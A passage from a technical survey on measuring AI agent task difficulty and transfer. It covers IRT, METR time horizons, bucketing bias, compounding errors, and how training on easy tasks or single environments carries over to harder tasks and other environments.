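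IRT, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the Rasch or one-parameter model, the chance that agent *j* completes task *i* is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the agent's ability and $b_i$ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the agent succeeds half the time. If the strong agents above have an ability of 2 and the weak agents an ability of 0, then task A has a difficulty of 2 and task B a difficulty of 0. The model predicts that the strong agents would complete B 88% of the time and the weak agents would complete A 12% of the time.

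The two groups need something in common, such as a third task that both have tried. Otherwise, an evaluator could add 5 to both the strong agents' ability and the difficulty of task A without changing any prediction about the observed results.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied the one-parameter model to 25 benchmarks, including GAIA, CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench-Mini. They prefer it to average failure rates because a task's difficulty should depend on the capability of the models that fail it. This matters most when some models have not attempted some tasks. If every model attempts every task equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the tasks exactly as their failure rates do and changes only the spacing between them.

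The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter $a_i$ for each task:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

A high $a_i$ means the task separates strong agents from weak ones sharply. If $a_i$ is near zero, perhaps because the scoring is faulty, success on the task is almost unrelated to ability. Liu and colleagues fitted this version in *BRIDGE*. On 170 METR tasks, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

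They then used that line to predict human times elsewhere. On Cybench, a benchmark of security challenges, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the time taken by the first people to solve the challenge. Predictions from plain success rates were much too short. The test left out challenges that no model had solved, because IRT cannot reliably estimate their difficulty. If every agent fails, any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data about equally well, so the estimate depends on the statistician's starting assumptions. Unsolved tasks are often the ones that matter most to someone testing agents on harder tasks.

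The strong link with human time seems to conflict with the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found for human measures such as school grade, but the range of tasks probably explains part of the difference. METR's tasks run from seconds to many hours, while a benchmark of exam questions covers a much narrower range. A measure that separates one-minute tasks from eight-hour tasks may help little in ranking questions that all take a few minutes.

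For agents, ability also depends on the harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split it into two parts:

$$P = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{harness}} - b_i)$$

The split makes it easier to link benchmarks, because two leaderboards often share models or harnesses but rarely share the same combination of the two. Ge and colleagues could therefore put four coding benchmarks on one scale. They caution that the formula assumes a harness helps every model equally, which may stop being true as developers train models for particular harnesses.

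Ge and colleagues also tried to predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent had attempted, using each task's description, tests, reference solution and code repository. This could save money, since evaluating one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs 350 to 500 dollars on average. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For new tasks within SWE-bench Verified, the best predictor had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. When they trained on three benchmarks and predicted results on SWE-bench Pro, the best predictor's AUC fell to 0.70, compared with 0.91 for an IRT model that had access to the actual results. They call such predictions a coarse first estimate. The predictions can help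 a benchmark builder choose which draft tasks to try first, but final buckets should be based on real runs or human times.

### METR's curve

METR puts human time in the place of the IRT difficulty parameter:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by the slope β each time *t* doubles. Each agent has its own slope, whereas in two-parameter IRT each task has its own.

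The average β on METR's original set of tasks was about 0.6. For an agent with that slope and a 4-hour horizon, the formula gives:

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 23% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. The same agent's 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. METR's 2026 analysis uses natural logarithms in the formula, which changes a β of 0.6 to 0.87 but leaves the curve the same.

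The percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, so a bucket of 2-hour tasks can contain many that are easy for an agent and many that are nearly impossible for it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Failures on easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. According to the formula, a strong agent should almost never fail a very short task, so a few real failures there flatten the fitted curve and move its midpoint towards longer tasks. METR also tried one slope for all models, which predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than separate slopes did. An evaluator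 with few tasks could reasonably use a single slope too.

### When does human time predict difficulty?

METR's formula is useful only if longer tasks are harder for agents. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested this on other benchmarks by measuring how steeply success fell as tasks got longer. The relationship was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the slope β was well above 0.6.

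The link between video length and success was weak for questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If 1 minute and 45 minutes are typical lengths for the two groups, β is only about 0.14. Video length is a poor substitute for human time because a person can skip through a video, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose annotations mark the parts of each video that a viewer needs in order to answer. Its success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points each time the length of those parts doubled, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

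METR suspects that answering questions about a longer video does not take more steps, whereas a longer programming task usually does and so gives an agent more chances to fail. For example, a question about two moments in a film takes about the same number of steps whether the film lasts ten minutes or an hour.

Price was no better as a measure of difficulty in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with the amounts clients paid. The success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant correlation with a job's price range, which surprised METR because the jobs call for skills similar to those in other coding benchmarks. A result from a single model cannot rule out a modest relationship, but it is reason enough not to treat expensive jobs as a hard bucket without further checks.

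METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope β below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. An agent with a 4-hour horizon would complete 73% of 15-minute tasks and 38% of 16-hour tasks, a small drop for tasks 64 times as long. The estimated horizon also becomes very sensitive to errors in the measured success rate. Near the 50% point, a success rate that is 5 percentage points too high raises the estimate by about 26% if β is 0.6, and by about 74% if β is 0.25. METR suggests reporting a plain percentage score in such cases.

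The cutoff is a judgement call. METR could apply the rule only where it had scores for individual tasks or groups of tasks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6. Its horizon estimates for those benchmarks therefore depend on an untested assumption that human time predicts difficulty about as well as it does for METR's own tasks.

### Buckets from an agent's own runs

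Evaluators often want to know which tasks are hard for a particular agent. They can run the agent several times on each task, sort the tasks it usually fails into the hard bucket, and report its success rate in each bucket. However, the success rates are biased if they come from the same runs used to sort the tasks.

Suppose every task in a benchmark has a true success rate of exactly 50%, so that none is harder than another. The evaluator runs each task 8 times. By luck, some tasks get 2 successes and others get 6. The evaluator then splits the tasks at the median, dividing those with exactly 4 successes at random between the two halves. The average distance from 4 successes is

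$$E|X-4| = 4\binom{8}{4}\Big/2^8 \approx 1.09$$

The lower half therefore averages 2.91 successes out of 8, or 36%, and the upper half averages 5.09, or 64%. The evaluator reports a gap of 27 percentage points between "hard" and "easy" tasks that are identical. Fresh runs would average 50% in both buckets.

This error can also look like an effect of training. Suppose the evaluator labels the tasks with runs from before training and then tests the trained agent. Even if the training did nothing, the agent's score appears to rise from 36% to 50% on the hard bucket and fall from 64% to 50% on the easy one, as if the agent had learned to do hard tasks and forgotten some easy ones.

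A strict rule for "easy" does not do much to reduce the effect of chance on the labels. *The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a question easy for a model if the model answers it correctly in all three attempts, and hard otherwise. If a model had a true success rate of 80% on every question, about half of the questions would be labeled easy and half hard. In the labeling runs, the model would score 100% on the easy questions, by definition, and 59% on the hard ones, but in fresh runs it would score 80% on both. The paper uses the labels to test whether a model's internal state predicts its own answers, so this is a problem only for someone who reuses the three attempts as scores.

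The simplest remedy is to use separate runs for labeling the tasks and scoring the agent. With 8 runs per task, the evaluator can label with the first 4 and score on the last 4, then swap the two sets and average the results. This removes the bias, but with only 4 runs per label, many borderline tasks still end up in the wrong bucket, which makes the difference between buckets look smaller than it is.

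Difficulty can also be estimated from other models' results. Kordi and colleagues used the results of thousands of models on a public leaderboard, then tested Qwen3 models that had not been used to produce the labels. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest of the ten bins to the hardest, so the labels were useful for new models too. However, these buckets describe what is hard for the models used for labeling, which may differ from what is hard for the agent under test. With IRT, too, an evaluator should leave out the agent's own results when estimating difficulty, especially if the table has only a dozen models.

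Human-assigned difficulty levels and human task times also avoid the error, because annotators' mistakes are unrelated to luck in the agent's runs. They are the natural choice for estimating how much human work an agent could take over, as long as human time predicts difficulty in that domain.

### How many buckets, and where to cut?

More buckets show more detail but leave fewer tasks in each. Kordi and colleagues could use ten because their smallest dataset had 756 questions. Splitting the 50 tasks of SWE-bench-Mini into ten buckets would leave five tasks in each, too few for a useful success rate.

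The accuracy of the difficulty measure also limits how narrow the bands can be. SWE-bench Verified divides its time bands at 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, so the boundaries are a factor of four apart. This spacing suits METR's formula, in which each fourfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Suppose a task has an estimated length of 2 hours, which is the middle of the 1-to-4-hour band on a log scale. If the estimate is about as accurate as METR's, there is roughly an even chance that the task's true length lies outside the band. The chance is about 37% with one person's measured time and about 8% with the geometric mean of four people's times. Narrower bands therefore make little sense unless several people have completed each task.

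Buckets can have fixed boundaries or equal numbers of tasks. Equal numbers give each bucket about the same statistical weight, but the boundaries depend on which tasks are in the benchmark. Adding a hundred easy tasks would push some "medium" tasks into the hard bucket. Fixed boundaries such as 1 hour and 4 hours keep their meaning when the set of tasks changes, but a bucket may end up nearly empty.

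It also helps to check how the tasks are spread along the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues rescaled IRT difficulty to run from 0 to 1 within each benchmark and measured the gaps between neighbouring tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Widest gap | Five widest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 5% of the range | 22% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 11% | 36% |
| SWE-bench-Mini | 50 | 15% | 47% |

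A wide gap in difficulty between tasks is a good place for a boundary, because a small error in a task's estimated difficulty will not move it into the next bucket. But if an agent improves only on tasks whose difficulty falls inside the gap, the benchmark cannot detect the improvement, however often the evaluator repeats the test. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill such gaps, and people checked the final versions. The questions covered mathematics, science, logic and instruction following, where writing a new item is much easier than building and testing a new agent task.

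Scores by bucket are also useful to a buyer whose work has a different mix of difficulties from the benchmark. Suppose 50% of a benchmark's tasks are easy, 30% are medium and 20% are hard. Agent A completes 90% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, while agent B completes 80%, 60% and 40%. On the whole benchmark, A scores 67% and B scores 66%. For a buyer whose tasks are 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard, A would score 46% and B would score 54%. When nobody knows the right mix, Sun and colleagues recommend giving equal weight to every part of the difficulty range. This is a neutral default and doesn't imply that real work is spread so evenly.

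### Does "medium" mean the same in two domains?

"Medium" difficulty usually doesn't mean the same thing across benchmarks. Whether an annotator assigns the label or it refers to the middle third of the tasks, it is relative to that benchmark. Sun and colleagues rescaled each benchmark separately, so tasks with a difficulty of 0.5 in GAIA and CORE-Bench Hard are each halfway along their own benchmark's range, but one may be much harder for an agent than the other.

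Human time has a common unit, but benchmarks measure it in different ways. METR's timings come from people new to the project, SWE-bench Verified's bands assume familiarity with the code, and Cybench uses the fastest solution in a competition. Even with identical methods, a web task and a coding task that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and METR's time horizons differ widely between domains. Buckets based on human time can show that an agent does worse on one-hour web tasks than on one-hour coding tasks, but not that the two sets were equally hard for it.

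IRT can put two domains on one scale if enough of the same models or harnesses have been tested on both, but it assumes that one kind of ability explains success on every task. Four coding benchmarks may come close to meeting this assumption, but it can fail even within a narrower field. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two distinct planning abilities. If one agent is better at shopping and another at laboratory work, no single list of difficulties can be right for both. An evaluator can check for this by fitting each domain separately and comparing the resulting agent rankings. If the rankings differ by more than chance would explain, it is safer to report each domain's buckets separately.

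### How buckets go stale

Buckets based on models' success rates quickly become outdated, because a task that most models failed one year may be easy for the next year's models. Human completion times do not depend on the models, but buckets based on these times can also stop being informative once an agent passes nearly every task in them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, METR found that human time strongly predicted success for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

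Adding harder tasks is the usual response. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times and the rest had estimates, so the bucket that matters most for the strongest agents has the least reliable labels. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements with this set were unreliable above 16 hours.

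New tasks also change the results for old models. After METR's update, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. To compare old and new models fairly, an evaluator has to run both on the new tasks, but METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For the missing models, the evaluator can still compare results on the tasks that appear in both versions of the task set, if someone kept the result of each task.

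## Does success on easier tasks carry over to harder ones?

A task can become harder for an agent just by becoming longer, as the estimate for 34-step WebShop attempts showed. Even if every step is familiar and equally difficult, an agent that independently succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Evaluators should therefore calculate how much decline compounding errors alone would cause before concluding that an agent cannot handle harder tasks.

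### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with length measured in skilled-human time. Success then decays like a radioactive sample. If *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

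$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting *S* to 0.8 gives $t = h\log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32h$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. With a slope β of 0.6, METR's logistic curve puts it at about a fifth. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the two models predict:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 77% |
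| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 23% |

The choice of statistical model matters most for tasks well beyond the agent's time horizon, and evaluators have the fewest tasks of that length. On 16-hour tasks, the logistic curve predicts almost four times as many successes as the alternative.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its older set of tasks. Given that 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes with a constant failure rate, or 58 minutes on a logistic curve with the usual slope. Claude Opus 4.5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest under either assumption.

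This comparison shows why it is risky to calculate an agent's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon. It can't show which model has the right shape, because METR read both horizons off a single fitted logistic curve, and the ratio of 0.09 is equivalent to that curve's slope of about 0.4. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

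Ord's model could also hold for every individual task but fail for the average. Suppose an agent has a 1-hour horizon on half of the tasks and a 16-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate in each half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts. Real tasks of similar length vary this much, as GPT-5's mixed results on METR's roughly 2-hour tasks showed.

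### Training on easy tasks

Compounding describes what happens to a fixed agent as tasks get longer. Easy tasks take less work to create and check, so a developer may also want to know whether practice on them makes an agent better at hard ones.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* tested this in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft) and BabyAI (finding and moving objects in a grid world). The researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard buckets according to how well Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, did on them before this training. They then trained separate copies of the model on each bucket using reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. The model tried each task eight times, and training made the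 actions in its better-than-average attempts more likely.

The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks. The last column is the improvement from training on easy tasks divided by the improvement from training on hard ones.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
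| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

In three environments, easy tasks were nearly as useful for training as hard ones. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so a score of 77.5 there doesn't necessarily mean the agent completed 77.5% of the tasks.

Training directly on SearchQA's hard questions raised the score only to 27.0. The apparent failure of transfer must therefore have some cause other than a lack of practice on hard questions, such as missing knowledge or a scoring rule that accepts only exact matches.

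Hard tasks remain difficult after an agent trains on easy ones. After this training, the 7B model scored 98.2 on TextCraft's easy tasks and 47.4 on its hard ones. Both scores had improved, but the gap between them had grown from 31 to 51 points.

Transfer from hard tasks to easy ones was even better. After training on hard tasks, the 7B model scored between 87.9 and 99.3 on easy tasks in all five environments, never more than 2.4 points below the model trained on easy tasks.

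The paper also recommends training on easy tasks first, then hard ones. For the 7B model, this beat training on hard tasks alone by 6.7 points on TextCraft's hard tasks and 5.0 points on BabyAI's, but did slightly worse in the other three environments. The hard test sets for TextCraft and BabyAI contain only 43 and 38 tasks, so the evidence for this order is weak.

### Exam questions give a different answer

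Kordi and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion with written questions. They divided each of six datasets into the ten difficulty bins mentioned in the previous section, based on IRT difficulty, using results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset. Repeating the analysis with a random quarter of the models gave almost the same difficulty ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998.

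They trained a model on one bin at a time using supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers. They then tested it on the other nine bins and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before fine-tuning. They repeated this with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training on one bin usually helped most on bins of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and at large differences accuracy often fell below the untrained model's. On MMLU-Pro, a 14B model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. Not every dataset followed this pattern. Training on ARC, a set of school science questions,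 had almost no effect on any other bin. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models.

Some of these tests were rather demanding. A tenth of MuSR, a set of questions about long stories, is about 76 questions, and a tenth of GSM8K is about 132, so the models had little to learn from. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because the models learned nothing measurable from bins of fewer than 55 questions. They also limited answers to 256 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less), which may have cut off correct solutions to the longer MATH problems. All of their MATH problems came from the dataset's highest difficulty level, so the "easy" ones were easy only relative to other problems at that level.

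### Why do the results disagree?

The two studies differ in at least four ways that could matter: the kind of task, the training method, the number of buckets and how the researchers chose them.

**Interactive or static tasks.** An untrained model can fail an interactive task for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the whole order into the search bar. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks shortened the 3B model's average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Learning to use the interface helps with both easy and hard tasks, whereas a model that can already answer multiple-choice questions has no such skill left to learn. This is a plausible reason for the large gains in the agent study.

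But an interactive environment doesn't guarantee transfer. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* trained agents with supervised fine-tuning on ALFWorld's easy types of chore, then tested them on its hard types. Ministral 3-8B completed 98.6% of the easy chores but only 34.4% of the hard ones. Before training, it had completed none of the hard ones. Qwen2.5-7B completed 86.3% of the easy chores and 21.3% of the hard ones.

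**Reinforcement or supervised training.** Those last two figures contrast with the 89.7% that the same Qwen model reached on hard ALFWorld tasks after reinforcement fine-tuning on easy ones. The training method may not explain the difference, because the studies split their tasks differently. The supervised study held out whole types of chore, while the reinforcement study sorted individual tasks by the model's success rate, which can put tasks of the same type in both the easy and hard groups.

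Another result from the supervised study suggests that unfamiliar procedures explain much of the difference. The researchers gave an untrained Ministral model four records of earlier attempts to read before each task. It completed 7.1% of the hard chores after reading records of easy chores and 62.8% after reading records of hard ones. Because the model was untrained, the training method can't have caused this difference. The results in ScienceWorld were less clear. There, the kind of record that helped more on hard tasks depended on whether the agent retrieved records once or at every step.

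The training method may still matter. Kordi and colleagues found that training on MATH's official answers or solutions made every model worse, so they replaced them with correct solutions written by the models. Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own attempts. But supervised training can transfer too. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that easy examples were often almost as useful as hard ones.

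When a study sorts tasks into two buckets, easy and hard, the hardest easy tasks are close in difficulty to the easiest hard ones. Training on one bucket and testing on the other therefore mixes small differences in difficulty with large ones. Kordi and colleagues found good transfer across small differences and poor transfer across large ones, so their results might have looked more encouraging with two buckets instead of ten.

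The five environments fit this explanation to some extent. Before training, the 7B model scored 69 points higher on easy SearchQA questions than on hard ones, compared with a difference of 19 to 32 points in the other environments. SearchQA also had the smallest share of improvement from easy training, for both the 7B and the 3B model. The other four environments show no consistent pattern across the two models, so this evidence is only suggestive.

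The agent study used the 7B model's own runs to define the buckets, so the selection error described in the previous section may have inflated the gains it reported on hard tasks. An error as large as the 14-point false gain in that section's example could explain the 11-point gain in SearchQA, but not the 60-point gain in WebShop.

The 3B model is a useful check because its runs did not determine the buckets. Training on easy tasks raised its hard-task score from 10.6 to 75.3 in WebShop and from 6.5 to 16.9 in SearchQA. These gains are about as large as the 7B model's, so bucket selection is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

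The best-supported explanation is that practice on easy tasks teaches an agent how to use an environment, and that this is enough for hard tasks that don't require a new procedure. The effects of the training method and the number of buckets are harder to judge because no study here varied either one alone. The agent results also come from only one family of models and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

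### Larger versions of the same game

A more controlled way to make a task harder is to keep its rules the same and increase its size. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with a two-agent game in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. The agents sit on opposite sides of a table and must sort objects into four bins. Each knows only some of the sorting rules, such as "the bear and the car go in the same row", and can reach only part of the table. On each turn, an agent can move an object or, in most versions of the game, exchange information with its partner.

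The researchers trained agents on games with 4, 5 or 6 objects and tested them on new games of those sizes and on games with 7 or 8 objects. In some tests they added a checker, a program that takes four proposed moves and picks the first one consistent with the rules and the information exchanged so far. The table shows success rates for agents based on Llama 3.1-8B.

| Agents | 4–6 objects | 7–8 objects |
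|---|---|---|
| Can ask and tell, write out their reasoning | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| The same, with the checker | 89.3% | 76.0% |
| Cannot communicate, no written reasoning | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| The same, with the checker | 94.3% | 89.0% |

For the communicating agents, the checker cut the drop in success rate on larger games from about 28 percentage points to 13, but part of this improvement comes from starting at a higher success rate. The odds of success were 3.2 times lower in the larger games without the checker and 2.6 times lower with it. The checker therefore made the agents much better at every size but only slightly less sensitive to size. It also combines the rules using an exact method that works for any number of objects, so the results with the checker don't show that the language model itself had learned to reason about larger games.

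The agents that couldn't communicate did surprisingly well for a different reason. The game rejects wrong placements, so an agent can try one bin after another until it finds the right one. This strategy also works in larger games if there are enough turns. These agents' success on harder tasks is therefore weak evidence that they could work out the right placements. The same strategy could do serious harm when a wrong move can't be undone, such as when sending a payment.

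The game also shows that simple compounding can underestimate success. Without the checker, the communicating agents put 79.4% of the objects in the right place in the smaller games. If each placement had succeeded or failed independently, they would have completed about 32% of games with five objects, the average size. They actually completed 58.7%. The mistakes were evidently concentrated in certain games, so more games had none.

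### Did reasoning models collapse on larger puzzles?

In June 2025, Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh used the same approach on models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

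The models' accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy reached zero, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The researchers took these results as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason about more complex problems.

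Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some models had explicitly stopped listing moves to save space. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the scoring counted every answer to those versions as a failure.

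The objection about unsolvable puzzles is right, and any score that includes those puzzles is wrong. The objection about output limits applies to only some of the Tower of Hanoi results. Accuracy had already fallen to about zero at ten disks, a puzzle that takes 1,023 moves to solve. At roughly ten tokens per move, listing those moves would take about 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000-token limit.

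Compounding errors could explain much of the remaining drop, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each extra disk. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. This looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

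But a constant error rate does not explain every result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed early in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the model may have seen few examples in training. If so, the model's familiarity with each puzzle mattered more than the number of moves.

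Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves, and reported high accuracy. The standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so this result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could reliably list the moves. An LLM agent that can run code needs only to know the method, so its success on large puzzles may depend more on its tools than on how many moves the model can list without a mistake.

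## Does training in one environment help in others?

The experiments on harder tasks let an agent practise in the same environment where it later took its test. To measure transfer between environments, researchers train several copies of one model, each in a single environment, and then test every copy in all of the environments. For a copy trained in environment *i* and tested in environment *j*, they compare its score with the model's score before training:

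$$\Delta_{i \to j} = S_j^{\text{trained in } i} - S_j^{\text{before}}$$

If *i* and *j* are the same, the difference is the held-in gain. Otherwise it is the held-out change, which is negative if training damaged a skill the model already had. Raw scores can mislead because some environments are easier for the model even before training. One agent trained in WebShop scored 79.2 in the grid world BabyAI and only 24.1 in ALFWorld's simulated house, but before training the model had scored 67.0 and 26.6, in the same order.

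### Large gains at home, small changes elsewhere

Those scores come from *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, which ran the experiment with the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 in the same five environments as its difficulty tests. The table shows how many points each copy of the 7B model gained or lost, with held-in gains in bold.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
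|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before training* | *28.6* | *31.2* | *33.6* | *26.6* | *67.0* |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

Across both models, agents gained 15 to 79 points in the environment they trained in. Their average change in the other environments ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points, depending on the training environment. Averaged over all training environments, this change was +3.3 points for the 3B model and +3.4 for the 7B model.

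About 60% of the 7B model's modest net held-out gain comes from BabyAI. In the three environments that don't give partial credit, the average held-out gain was only 0.9 points for the 7B model and 1.9 for the 3B model.

The 7B model's largest held-out gain, 18.5 points, came from training on SearchQA and testing in WebShop. Both environments have a search function. From SearchQA, the agent learned to search for a few key details instead of the whole order and to find the relevant parts of long result pages. Training in WebShop added only 2.1 points on SearchQA, so transfer between environments that share a skill can be strong in only one direction. Agents trained in other environments did not learn to recover from a bad search. On SearchQA, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same query, while the agent trained on SearchQA made its query more specific.

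Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The researchers suggest that the agent had come to rely on a list of available actions, which BabyAI provides but their version of WebShop doesn't. That is plausible, but differences between the two environments can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same kind of training. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions in 6 of the 20 held-out combinations.

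The paper's abstract originally described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than transfer across difficulty levels. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls transfer to unseen environments "unstable", which fits these results better.

### A study that found losses

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

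The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. The "20-step" model was briefly fine-tuned with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The "warmed-up" model received supervised training on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld, mixed with some of the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of both models for 150 steps in one environment at a time.

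| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step | *Before training* | *25.8%* | *34.4%* | *12.5%* | *3.1%* |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0%** | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8% | **58.0%** | 12.8% | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | **48.5%** | – |
| Warmed-up | *Before training* | *21.9%* | *38.3%* | *14.1%* | *18.0%* |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
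| | WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
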